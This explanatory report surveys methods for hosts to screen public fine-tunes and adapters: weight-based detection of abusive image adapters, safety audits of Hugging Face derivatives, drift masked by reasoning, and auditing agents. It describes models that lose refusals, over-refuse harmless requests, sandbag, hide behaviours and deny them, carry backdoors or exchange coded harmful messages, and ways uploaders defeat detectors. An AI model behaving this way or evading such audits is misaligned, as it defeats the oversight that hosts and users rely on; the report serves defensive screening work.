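Each noise sample goes through the 30 steps the researchers would need to generate one image, so probing an adapter with 512 samples takes about as much computing as generating 512 images. The FLUX result suggests that four samples may sometimes be enough, which would greatly reduce the computing required, but only if the classifier was detecting content there and not the adapters' origin.

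Gaussian probing also computes a compressed picture that the decoder could display. Suriyakumar and colleagues never decode it and describe the method as legally viable, but a host would still want its own legal advice. Reading u₁ does not produce such a picture, although the host still has to possess the adapter.

Access to training examples may matter more than computing power. Very few organisations can lawfully hold CSAM adapters, and a host would need to work with one of them to train a Gaussian probing classifier. Any host can train the harmless adapters used for u₁, and about 80 per subject were enough for most of the method's accuracy on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

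Africa and colleagues compared the methods on the same harmless adapters. Reading u₁ was better for telling groups of species apart and for age (AUROC 0.993 vs 0.967). Gaussian probing was slightly better on the seven subjects (0.986 vs 0.976). The comparison may be unfair to Gaussian probing, because they took activations from a single layer, while Suriyakumar and colleagues got better results by combining several. Using both methods raised the AUROC for the seven subjects to 0.993–0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses.

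Neither method has had a thorough test against people trying to evade it. Added noise, rescaling and compression hardly affected u₁. But Africa and colleagues also found two evasion techniques that were moderately effective, and withheld the details. They separately trained 60 adapters to show people of a certain age only when the prompt contained a trigger word. The AUROC for age was 0.83 overall and 0.96 for children, without the classifier knowing the trigger. (They give the chance level as 0.33, but for AUROC it is 0.5.)

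### From apparent age to the real target

Africa and colleagues use age as a stand-in for CSAM because they can lawfully train adapters on ordinary pictures of children. A detector trained this way finds adapters that depict children, so it would presumably also give high scores to a storybook illustrator's adapter or one made from family photographs. The method needs a way to separate these from adapters that produce CSAM, and the published false alarm tests don't measure how well it could do so.

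Those tests used other kinds of harmless adapter. The age detector made no confident prediction for any of 627 adapters trained on birds, scenes, objects, textures or land cover, or for any of 100 adapters trained on people without age labels. This shows that the detector doesn't react to everything unfamiliar. But the adapters most likely to cause false alarms are those that innocently depict children, and the detector is meant to give those a high score.

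A host could add a second detector, trained on lawful adult material, and look for adapters that score high for both children and sexual content. This might fail if u₁ captures only the stronger of the two subjects. Africa and colleagues found that using the three strongest directions per matrix raised the AUROC only from 0.979 to 0.985, but every adapter in that test had a single subject, so the extra directions had little more to capture. They could matter more for an adapter trained on a combination of subjects.

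Researchers could test this step with harmless subjects. They could train one detector for children and another for football, using separate sets of adapters, and then apply both to adapters trained on pictures of children playing football. If either detector failed, there would be little reason to trust the approach with CSAM. If both worked, an authorised organisation could apply u₁ to the harmful adapters it already holds, without generating images and with very little computation.

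Africa and colleagues tested the detector on 270 adapters trained on mixtures of pictures of children and adults, with children making up between 10% and 90%. The detector's estimated probability that the subject was a child rose steadily with the share of children, and passed 0.5 when that share was about 55%. A host that used 0.5 as its cutoff would miss many adapters in which children were a substantial minority. The mixtures combined children's and adults' faces, so they don't show what happens when an adapter combines age with sexual content.

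Drawings are another gap, because the UK offence covers some non-photographic images but the age adapters were trained on realistic synthetic faces. Neither study's definition of a harmful adapter covers adapters that cause harm only when combined with others.

### When harmful adapters are rare

Even with an AUROC of 0.993, screening could produce many false alarms on a large host. Among 100,000 harmless adapters, an average of 700 would rank above each harmful one. The AUROC also doesn't show how many harmful adapters would rank near the top.

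The studies also used too few harmless adapters to measure very low false positive rates. Finding no confident errors among 627 adapters shows only that the rate is below about 0.5%, which still allows nearly 500 false alarms in 100,000 adapters. If ten of those 100,000 adapters were harmful, even a screen that caught all ten could raise about 50 false alarms for each one. To learn whether the rate is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, a host would have to screen a much larger sample of its own adapters and investigate the flags.

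Image adapters are usually harder to investigate than language models because reviewers can't generate images to check them, whereas they can ask a language model questions and read its answers. Reviewers can compare any example pictures on the adapter's page with databases of known abuse images, read its training records if it has any, and look at the account's other uploads. If an adapter has no records and nothing suspicious on its page, they may still be unable to judge it without help from an authorised organisation.

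## Testing how public fine-tunes behave

The most direct way to find out whether a language model still refuses harmful requests is to send it some and read the answers. This takes longer than comparing weights, and the result depends on the choice of requests, the model's setup and who judges the answers.

### An audit of public models

*Safety Direction Adapter* includes an audit of fine-tunes published on Hugging Face. Two researchers at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) started with the roughly 2,700 tagged derivatives of four small base models. They kept the 1,298 whose model cards contained certain words about training methods or safety, then had a language model check what each card documented. Only 362 of these cards described the training data, and 147 covered safety. The researchers then picked a varied set by hand from the best-documented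 models in two families.

The final 14 models are the chat versions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B, the original pretrained Llama-3.2-1B, and 11 derivatives. Each model has four scores out of 100, where higher is better. The safety score reflects how often the model responds safely to general harmful requests, and the cyber score does the same for requests to help with hacking. The third score reflects how often the model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous. The fourth covers general knowledge and reasoning.

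The requests are 12,538 prompts from 15 public benchmarks. The researchers used about 60% of the prompts to build a patch that restores refusals, so the published scores come from the other 40%, or about 5,000 prompts. Within each score, every benchmark has equal weight regardless of its size.

The table gives each model's change from its family's chat version, in percentage points. Negative numbers are losses.

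| Model, as its card describes it | Safety | Cyber | Answering harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B family** | | | |
| Original pretrained model | −17.5 | −34.5 | +3.5 |
| Chat, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −29.9 | −0.8 |
| Function calling | −5.7 | +4.3 | −1.7 |
| Code generation | −3.1 | −2.1 | +12.6 |
| Cyber threat assessment | −2.0 | +16.2 | +10.3 |
| Refusals removed | −1.9 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
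| Generating API calls | −1.1 | −4.9 | −0.9 |
| Step-by-step instructions | +6.2 | +11.6 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B family** | | | |
| Competitive programming | −13.5 | −15.8 | −9.0 |
| Instructions, trained on "harm data" | −2.7 | +2.9 | −18.6 |
| Guardrail (checks other models' output) | +0.5 | −4.3 | −23.0 |
| Tool use | +18.5 | +8.2 | −29.7 |

The researchers report a mean safety loss of 4.9 points for the Llama family. That average includes the original pretrained model, which is not a fine-tune and never had the chat version's safety training. The seven actual derivatives lost 3.1 points on average, and about two thirds of that came from one model. The Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points on average, but the best and worst were 32 points apart.

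The tool-use model had the largest gain in the table, responding safely to more harmful requests, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell by nearly 30 points. A screen that counted only refusals of harmful requests would rank it as the safest model in the audit, when it may just have become more likely to refuse requests of any kind.

### Whether a model's name predicts its behaviour

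In the audit, the model trained on safety data lost 14.2 points of safety, while the model with its refusals removed lost 1.9. A reviewer going by names would probably start with the model that had its refusals removed and leave the one trained on safety data until last.

The appendix helps explain the second result. The safety-data model's card lists its training data as a content-safety dataset published by Nvidia and its task as ordinary conversation. The researchers compared it with Llama's chat version, which may not be its real parent. In the weight matrix they measured, the original pretrained Llama, the safety-data model and the code-generation model each differ from the chat version by 18.3%, while the other Llama derivatives differ by at most 3.8%. Both makers therefore probably started from the pretrained model, which lacks the refusals trained into the chat version. Compared with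 the pretrained model, the safety-data model scored 3.3 points higher on safety and the code-generation model 14.4 points higher.

The safety-data model also seems to be partly broken. When asked about Pikachu's birthday, it replied with a question about the next full moon. On one of the safety benchmarks, judges are instructed to count any answer that doesn't clearly refuse as a successful attack, so irrelevant text lowers a model's safety score even when it's harmless.

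The description of the "harm data" model is misleading in the other direction. The audit describes its training as harmful, but the model lost only 2.7 points of safety and refused many more harmless requests than before. The researchers also tested a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the same dataset, and its refusals of harmless requests rose by 19.8 points. In most of the published examples, both models refuse harmful requests. The dataset may well pair harmful requests with refusals, which would make it safety training despite its name. The larger model still did 22.4 points worse on the cyber score while gaining 3.3 points on safety, so a general safety test would have missed its main weakness.

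The audit also has results for four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B and four of Qwen3.5-27B. Across all the sizes, four derivatives have model cards that describe removing refusals or a "jailbreak", which has the same aim. Three of these lost 1.9, 6.4 and 0.3 points on safety, and the fourth gained 3.8. The four coding fine-tunes lost 3.1, 13.5, 13.3 and 4.1 points. On average, the coding models lost 8.5 points and the models with refusals removed lost 1.2, which is the opposite of what their names suggest.

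This contradicts the tests by Lin and colleagues, in which edited models answered 68% of harmful prompts without a refusal phrase, while their base models answered 12.5%. One likely reason is that the NICT researchers gave every model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling it to refuse unsafe requests. Someone who downloads an uncensored model to misuse it would leave that prompt out. The edit to the small Llama model may also have hardly worked, since the published examples show the model refusing in the usual way. The audit is therefore weak evidence that models advertised as uncensored are safe, but better evidence that a reviewer can't assume ordinary coding models are safe.

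Measurements of the weights and internal states did not rank the models much better. The researchers estimated the direction in each model's internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and measured its similarity to the chat version's direction. Across the 12 small models, the rank correlation between this similarity and the overall loss on all four scores was −0.23, where −1 would be perfect prediction and 0 would be none. One of the Qwen3.5-27B derivatives had a similarity of 1.00 because the researchers measured at layer 28 and its adapter changed only layers 48 to 63.

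### When the judges disagree

Three language models judged every answer, and the majority label was used. The researchers report that all three judges agreed on only 22.4% of nearly 276,000 answers from models with the patch applied, less than the 25% expected if each had chosen between two labels at random. The judges may still have been better than chance, because a strict judge and a lenient one can disagree often while both respond to the content. But when the researchers had another AI system check 240 answers from each of four benchmarks, it agreed with the majority on 79.2% of answers for a standard set of harmful requests and only 52.5% for a set about hacking.

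Random errors by the judges make models look more alike than they are. If a judge mislabels a share e of both the safe and the unsafe answers, a true difference of d between two models appears as (1 − 2e)d. If e is 0.2, a 30-point loss of safety would look like an 18-point loss. Some of the small differences in the table could therefore be larger than they appear.

The choice of judge can turn a measured gain into a slight loss. By majority vote, the patch raised the Llama family's safety score by 8.5 points. Two of the three judges, taken alone, gave a change of −0.1 points for the same answers, after the researchers excluded two models with inconsistent totals. The researchers describe their figures as indications of direction, and no human checked a sample of the labels.

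They also point out that they chose well-documented models, so the averages don't estimate how much safety a typical fine-tune on Hugging Face loses. Poorly documented models might do better or worse.

### The same recipe with another random seed

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much a safety result can change for trivial reasons. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. With some additional runs, this produced 150 checkpoints. They gave each checkpoint 440 unsafe requests covering 44 kinds of risk, and used a language model trained for the purpose to judge whether the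 checkpoint had complied.

In the most extreme case, Llama checkpoints trained on the same data with the same settings complied with between 73% and 82% of the 440 requests, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Even if a publisher fully documented the training recipe, a reviewer's prediction of the compliance rate would still be uncertain by several percentage points.

Some of that range comes from the test, because at normal settings a model chooses its words partly at random. Fraser and colleagues gave the same models the same requests five times, and the results varied more for the fine-tunes than for the base models. When they removed this randomness by always taking the most likely next word, results still differed between seeds. A reviewer can average out the randomness in the answers by repeating a test, but differences between seeds are real differences between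 models, and only testing the published model can reveal them.

Randomness in the answers can also shift the average. Llama models complied more often at the normal setting than when they always chose the most likely word, while Mistral models showed no clear difference. The ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher testing a single Llama fine-tune might have found the opposite effect. Scores from two laboratories are therefore hard to compare unless both used the same settings.

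Both models complied more often after fine-tuning, whichever dataset was used. Fraser and colleagues describe both as instruction-tuned, but the names they give belong to the pretrained versions, which have had little or no safety training. Models that refused more often before fine-tuning could show larger drops in refusals.

In additional runs, Fraser and colleagues tested whether training itself causes the damage. They kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but replaced the answers with ones that Llama had written. Training Llama on its own answers did far less damage than training it on the originals, so most of the harm seems to come from content or formatting that is new to the model. This suggests that the source of the training data matters more for triage than whether a model was fine-tuned, although the evidence comes from only one small model.

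Compliance is also an imperfect measure of harm. The researchers scored how offensive the models' answers were when asked to write hate speech. Mistral's answers became more offensive after training on Dolly. Llama complied with more requests as training continued, but its answers hardly became more offensive, and some that counted as compliance were essentially harmless.

### The smallest change a test can detect

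Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks his instrument the way laboratories check their scales, which is to measure the same object twice to see how much the reading varies, then measure known weights. He applies this method to two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen can write out its reasoning before it answers, and users can switch this off.

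Kaplan made the known weights by fine-tuning the models on 6,000 medical questions, varying only the share of answers that contained subtly harmful advice. The number of examples and the amount of training stayed the same.

He then asked three sets of questions unrelated to medicine. The first tests self-interest, meaning whether the model would take more resources or power than its task needs. The second tests whether the model accepts being stopped or modified. Each of these two sets has 30 questions, and each question is asked in six wordings. The third set has 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. "Drift" is the change in the share of good answers.

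When the same model is asked every question twice, any drift between its answers should be due to chance. In 40 comparisons on self-interest, the typical difference was about 3 points. Two of the 40 looked statistically significant, the number expected from a 5% error rate.

The standard error of a comparison, SE, measures how much the result would vary if the tester repeated it with similar questions. The smallest drift that a test will detect 80% of the time is

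(1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE.

The 1.96 keeps false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the 80% chance of detection. Because SE is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

The smallest detectable drift in self-interest was about 3 points when Qwen reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change in refusals was 11 to 23 points. To detect a 5-point loss of refusals as reliably, a reviewer would need between 170 and 760 such requests.

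By the same formula, the five safety benchmarks in the NICT audit are large enough to detect differences of roughly 6 points or more between two models, if about half of the answers fail. Only four of the 12 safety changes in the table are clearly larger than that. Comparing the two models' answers prompt by prompt would lower this threshold, and errors by the judges would raise it.

In Kaplan's tests, the judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the random variation, so he recommends adding questions over finding a better judge. He measured the judge's contribution by having it label the same answers twice, and the labels matched 98.5% of the time. The NICT results show why his advice has limits, since labelling answers twice doesn't reveal errors the judge makes both times. Kaplan's judge also agreed with reviewers on 71 of 72 answers to harmful requests, a check that the NICT audit lacks.

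A host copying this method should also keep the equipment the same, because readings of the same unmodified Qwen model varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

### Reasoning can hide a change

Kaplan tested fine-tunes of Qwen with reasoning switched on and found no detectable drift in self-interest until 90% of the training answers were harmful. The same fine-tunes showed large changes when he switched the reasoning off.

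| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in self-interest with reasoning (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Drift in self-interest without reasoning (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

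The true rates of harmful medical advice are probably higher, because the judge recognised only 77% of answers that were known to be harmful.

A small amount of reasoning hid most of the drift. For the model trained on 75% harmful answers, 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, even though Kaplan usually cut the model off before it had finished. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots or a repeated sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, but the effect was smaller and the evidence for it is weaker. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may mainly have changed how the model behaves when it answers directly.

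The same may be true of refusals lost through harmless training. After training on only correct medical advice, Qwen's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 9 points with reasoning, which is within the noise, and by 31 points without it. The rate fell by 19 points for Llama, which doesn't reason before answering. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with what Qi and colleagues found in older models.

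Reviewers should therefore test a reasoning model with its reasoning both on and off. Users often switch it off or shorten it to save time and money. A host that can run only one test should probably run it with reasoning off. That test revealed far more of the drift, and it is cheaper because the model writes less.

Kaplan also took readings of the models' internal states, which changed steadily with the harmful share of the training data even when the models' answers after reasoning did not. But these readings were a poor way to distinguish harmful training from harmless training. Training Qwen on correct advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading without making its answers worse, and this shift was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful advice. A host that flagged models with large shifts would therefore flag many harmless medical assistants. Kaplan could separate the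 two effects because he had trained a matching model on correct advice, but a host has no matching model for a derivative that someone else made.

Averaging several kinds of behaviour can hide a problem too. In a preliminary run with seven kinds, the overall score of the model trained only on harmful answers fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, even though its score for self-interest fell by about 18 points.

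### Which subjects do the most damage

Seth and colleagues provide the best comparison of training subjects, because they used the same training recipe and the same seven tests for every model. The changes in average refusal rate, in percentage points, were:

| Base model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
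| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not tested | not tested |

Fine-tuning on general instructions seriously damaged all four models. If this held for public fine-tunes, a host could reasonably test general chat models before maths tutors. It would be unclear where to place coding models, which also had uneven results in the NICT audit.

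Most subjects have only one training dataset, so the table can't separate the effect of maths, for example, from the effect of one particular set of maths problems. Gaps of a few points also mean little, given the differences between seeds that Fraser and colleagues found.

An average can also hide a failure on one test. The medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another standard benchmark, so a host that used only HarmBench might have approved the model.

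A test of the fine-tune's intended skill would not have given any warning either. Seth and colleagues trained a separate clinical assistant on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on a medical exam stayed the same, but its refusal rate on HarmBench fell by 29.5 percentage points from 87%.

### How short a first test can be

Many of these losses are large enough for a short test to detect. Suppose a base model refuses 80% of harmful requests. To have the same 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%, a reviewer would need to test each model on about 36 requests. Detecting a fall to 75% would take about 1,100 requests per model. A short test is therefore a reasonable screen for severe losses, but a model that passes it could still be noticeably less safe than its parent.

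For most derivatives, loading the model would take longer than asking 36 questions. Adapters are easier to test because a host wouldn't have to reload the base model for each one. Kaplan ran each base model alongside its fine-tunes on one server, and a host could do the same with many adapters. The host could also test the base model thoroughly once and reuse the result for every derivative.

The 36 requests would need to cover several benchmarks, and more than one language if people use the model in several. Even then, the test would mostly detect lost refusals. A list of harmful requests doesn't test for the problem in Kaplan's 75% model, which gave harmful answers to ordinary medical questions.

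### Testing the base model at its worst

Another approach is to assume that someone will remove the refusals, and to test the base model once without them. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), researchers from the non-profit FAR.AI define the "safety gap" as the difference in dangerous capability between a model with and without its safeguards. They removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights, then tested the models' knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber threats. The gap grew with model size. Losing refusals therefore probably matters less in the 1-to-2-billion-weight models of the NICT audit than in a large model.

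*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI, before releasing gpt-oss, trained the model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking challenges. The resulting models were less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. They were at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI cited these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

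A host can replace many tests of derivatives by testing the base model once with its refusals removed, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends doing before release. Removing refusals gives users access to what a model can already do. If the base model still can't help with a dangerous task, neither can any derivative that has lost its refusals and learned nothing new, whether its maker removed them deliberately or by accident. The host could review those derivatives later and start with larger models, or with derivatives that have suspicious training data.

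Testing may underestimate the limit, because testers may fail to bring out an ability that someone else later finds a way to use, for instance by connecting the model to better tools. The result should therefore include a date, and the host should repeat the test when methods improve.

The limit also doesn't cover what a derivative learns from new data. If someone trains a model on a private collection of working malware, the base model may never have seen anything like it, so removing the base model's refusals would not reveal what the derivative can do. OpenAI's training for capability covers part of this risk, but only for biology and cybersecurity, and only as far as its researchers got with their data and time. Merging can also combine skills from several parent models, and testing one of them doesn't cover the others.

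Kaplan's medical models show that the new behaviour need not involve specialist knowledge. Qwen gave no harmful answers to new medical questions after training on correct advice, but after training on harmful advice it gave them to 54% of the questions when it didn't reason first. The people asking wanted sound advice, so refusing harmful requests was not the relevant protection. A test of the base model's most dangerous knowledge would not have predicted these harmful answers.

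Some harm also depends on how many people can use a capability, even if the maximum capability stays the same. An uncensored copy of a capable model may be no more dangerous than what an expert could make in an afternoon, but people who couldn't make it themselves can use it. A host can learn from worst-case testing how bad the misuse of such a copy could be. Reviewers still have to test the derivative itself, with questions that suit its purpose, to decide whether a published medical assistant is safe for patients or what a model trained on unfamiliar data has learned.

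## Risk scores from auditing agents

Writing test questions to suit each derivative takes expert time, and an auditing agent might do some of this work. Such an agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to query another model, and chooses each step based on what it has found so far. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an agent that investigates a fine-tuned model and scores its risk from 0 to 10.

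The study's auditing agent was designed for companies like OpenAI that let customers fine-tune closed models. Such a company receives the customer's training data, runs the training itself and can refuse to release the result. A host of open-weight models has less information and less control, which affects how much of the study applies to it.

### How an audit works

The agent is Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, without any extra training for the job. Its instructions define scores of 0 to 2 as minimal risk and 9 or 10 as severe, systematic safety failures. It can have up to six tools:

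- reading individual training examples;
- getting a summary of the whole dataset from a cheaper model, which picks out suspicious examples;
- sending the same request to the fine-tune and to the original model;
- running a fixed benchmark, the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues;
- running an adjustable version of that benchmark, with a different system prompt or reworded requests;
- running Python code, for instance to decode a message.

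In a typical audit, the agent reads some training examples and guesses what they teach. It then sends both models harmful requests in the same form as the examples. If only the fine-tune complies, the agent can use the adjustable benchmark to measure how often this happens. Finally, the agent writes a report and gives a score.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tunes of OpenAI models, five harmless and eight made with known attacks. Two attacks make the model comply with harmful requests under a particular system prompt, and two teach it to exchange encoded harmful messages. One plants a backdoor, and another hides a few adversarial examples in a large harmless dataset. Another trains the model to write insecure software, which can also make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The last trains it on number sequences from a misbehaving model, which can pass on the misbehaviour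 even though the numbers look harmless.

OpenAI's moderation filter flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets. In the dataset with hidden adversarial examples, it flagged only examples from the harmless part.

### What each tool adds

For each set of tools, the researchers ran 20 audits per model, which makes 160 audits of attacks and 100 of harmless fine-tunes. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

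| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% | 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning only | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Fixed benchmark only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questioning | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questioning, fixed benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questioning, adjustable benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
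| Data, questioning, summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questioning, adjustable benchmark, summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| All of these and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

Training data is the most useful single source. An agent that could only read the data had a higher AUROC than the agent with every tool, while one that could only question the models did little better than guessing. But the agent often missed the coded messages, the number sequences and the hidden adversarial examples when it looked at only a few training examples. The summary tool helped it find the hidden adversarial examples.

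The table has no row for an agent with the adjustable benchmark but without the training data, so it is unclear how much the benchmark's value depends on the agent first reading the data to find out what to adjust.

### Why fixed benchmarks miss conditional behaviour

A fixed benchmark sends every model the same requests in the same form. Suppose a model gives harmful answers at rate h when some condition holds and at rate b otherwise. If a share c of the test requests meets the condition, the benchmark measures

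c·h + (1 − c)·b.

When c is zero, the result equals b, no matter how many requests the tester adds. The agent's reports on five of the attacks show how large the gap can be.

| Kind of attack | Harmful answers to ordinary requests | Harmful answers when the condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| Particular system prompt, first attack | 10% | 84% |
| Particular system prompt, second attack | 0.7% | 31.3% |
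| Adversarial examples hidden in harmless data | 2.3% | 51% |
| Backdoor trigger | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| Coded messages | 14.3% | 34.7% |

A harmless model fine-tuned on Alpaca gave harmful answers to 7.3% of ordinary requests, so ranking models by the fixed benchmark would put it at higher risk than three of these five attacks. The agent could test the right condition because the training data contained it.

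Egler and colleagues chose attacks that get past ordinary checks. Many derivatives on a public host have simply lost their refusals, and a fixed benchmark should detect those more reliably than it detected the attacks in this study, where its AUROC was 0.761.

### One false alarm in 100 audits

The 56.2% detection rate in the last row depends on the result of a single audit. Egler and colleagues flag scores of 9 and 10, which catches 90 of the 160 attack audits and wrongly flags one of the 100 harmless ones, a 1% false positive rate. Raising the cutoff to 10 removes that false alarm but catches only ten attack audits, or 6.2%. If the harmless audit had scored 8, the cutoff of 9 would have given 56.2% detection with no false alarms.

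In the row above it, the agent had no Python and detected only 4.2% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Python helps with coded messages, but that can't explain most of the gap, because the two sets of tools perform almost equally at a 5% false positive rate. More likely, a few harmless audits got the top score by chance.

The 100 harmless audits are 20 audits of each of five models, so they are not independent cases. If they were, one false alarm would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Repeating an audit shows how much the score varies for one model, but gives little idea of how the agent would score a different harmless model. Suppose one in ten harmless fine-tunes gets a 9 from the agent almost every time. A random sample of five would have a 59% chance of including none of them, and the researchers would then see almost no false alarms.

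The usual correction is an effective sample size,

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of audits, m is the number per model, and ρ is the correlation between scores for the same model. With n = 100, m = 20 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the audits are worth about ten independent ones. If ρ is 1, they are worth five. Five harmless models without a single false alarm would show, at 95% confidence, only that the agent flags fewer than 45% of harmless models.

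The detection rate has the same weakness, since it averages over only eight attacks and the agent did much worse on some than on others. The cutoff of 9 comes from the same audits that measure its false positive rate, and the full set of tools is the best of nine tool sets at that rate. A host that adopted this cutoff and tool set should expect somewhat worse results on new models. It could learn far more about false alarms by auditing 300 different harmless fine-tunes once each than by auditing five of them 60 times each.

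The scores are also too coarse for ranking. Half of the attack audits gave a score of 9, so a host with more models scoring 9 than it can review would need another way to order them.

### Pooling several audits

Egler and colleagues also ran ten audits per model and gave the reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and question the model, this raised detection without false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%, while AUROC rose less, from 0.788 to 0.843. Pooling audits may therefore help mainly by correcting the occasional extreme score for a harmless model, although the test used the same five harmless models.

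Pooling also helped in an earlier Anthropic project, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found a model's hidden goal in 13% of attempts, while a group of agents working in parallel found it in 42%. Single agents tended to fixate on their first idea.

### Harmless fine-tunes with real faults

Some harmless fine-tunes got high scores for good reasons. One model had learned to link protein sequences to diseases from 5,000 legitimate examples. In one audit, it answered questions about weaponising proteins that the original model refused, and the agent gave it a 6. A model trained on Kashmiri text responded to requests about bombs and poison in Kashmiri, though mostly with gibberish, and got a 4. A third model, trained on requests that openly asked for insecure code for teaching purposes, also wrote insecure code for ordinary requests and got a 6.

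The agent also gave a 6 to the attack that used number sequences. It correctly described the fault in the model trained to write insecure software but gave that model an 8, so a cutoff of 9 would miss both.

With more tools, the agent became better at finding small losses of safety, so it gave higher risk scores to some harmless models as well as to attacks. Egler and colleagues point out that a strong enough agent can get harmful answers from almost any harmless model. This may be why the full set of tools has a lower AUROC than some smaller sets.

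In this study, a false positive is a high score for a model whose maker meant no harm. A company deciding whether to block a paying customer has good reason to count that as an error, but a host looking for accidental safety loss might count flagging the protein model as a success.

### Newer agents and newer attacks

Claude Sonnet 4 is no longer among the strongest models, but nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test with a 2026 model. The choice of model affects the results. Using training data and questioning, o3 detected 16.6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, while Sonnet 4 detected 20.3%. Qwen 2.5 72B rarely gave harmless models high scores but was poor at exposing attacks.

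*Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) provides the closest thing to an update, a test in which recent models read the training data but did not query the fine-tuned models. The models reliably flagged several older attacks that use only harmless-looking examples, including the two that rely on a system prompt. Nearly all the models found nothing wrong with the data for a newer, similar attack. Access to the training data therefore doesn't guarantee detection, even when a stronger model reads it.

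### Audits without the training data

A company that trains a model knows what data it used, but a host usually has no training data to give the auditing agent, or at most an unconfirmed dataset name from the model's page.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were not given the target models' training data. The targets were 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and to deny it when asked. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of audits when the agent could only chat with the target. The best extra tool, in which a second model writes many opening passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

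These rates are hard to compare with Egler and colleagues' results. Every model in the test had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model. The agent was also allowed ten guesses, while a host needs one score. Each model ran with a system prompt naming the fictional assistant it was trained to play, but a host wouldn't know which system prompt brings out a public derivative's hidden behaviour.

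Average success across the tools also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model, ranging from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Tools that read the model's internal state, which a host could use because it has the weights, did worse than the best prompting-based tools. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often ignored useful tools or drew the wrong conclusion from their output.

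Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead train an adapter that makes a fine-tune describe its own behaviour. They made almost 600 fine-tunes with known behaviours from one base model, then trained a single adapter on all of them. The adapter also works on other fine-tunes of the same base model. On nine models that exchange harmful messages in code, one of five guesses was right 57.8% of the time, and the method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine. It needed none of those models' training data.

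On the AuditBench models, an agent with this adapter succeeded 59% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the advantage may be only about one percentage point. The adapter also produces false reports. It described deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models that deliberately underperformed, and in 15.8% of answers from similar models that didn't. A host would need a new adapter for each base model, and the method works less well on small models, which are common among public derivatives.

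Hosts face a more serious problem, because every uploader controls the weights of the model they upload. *Defeating introspection adapters* describes how someone with that control can, with little effort, change the weights so that the adapter fails while the model's answers stay the same. This is less of a concern for a company that does the training itself.

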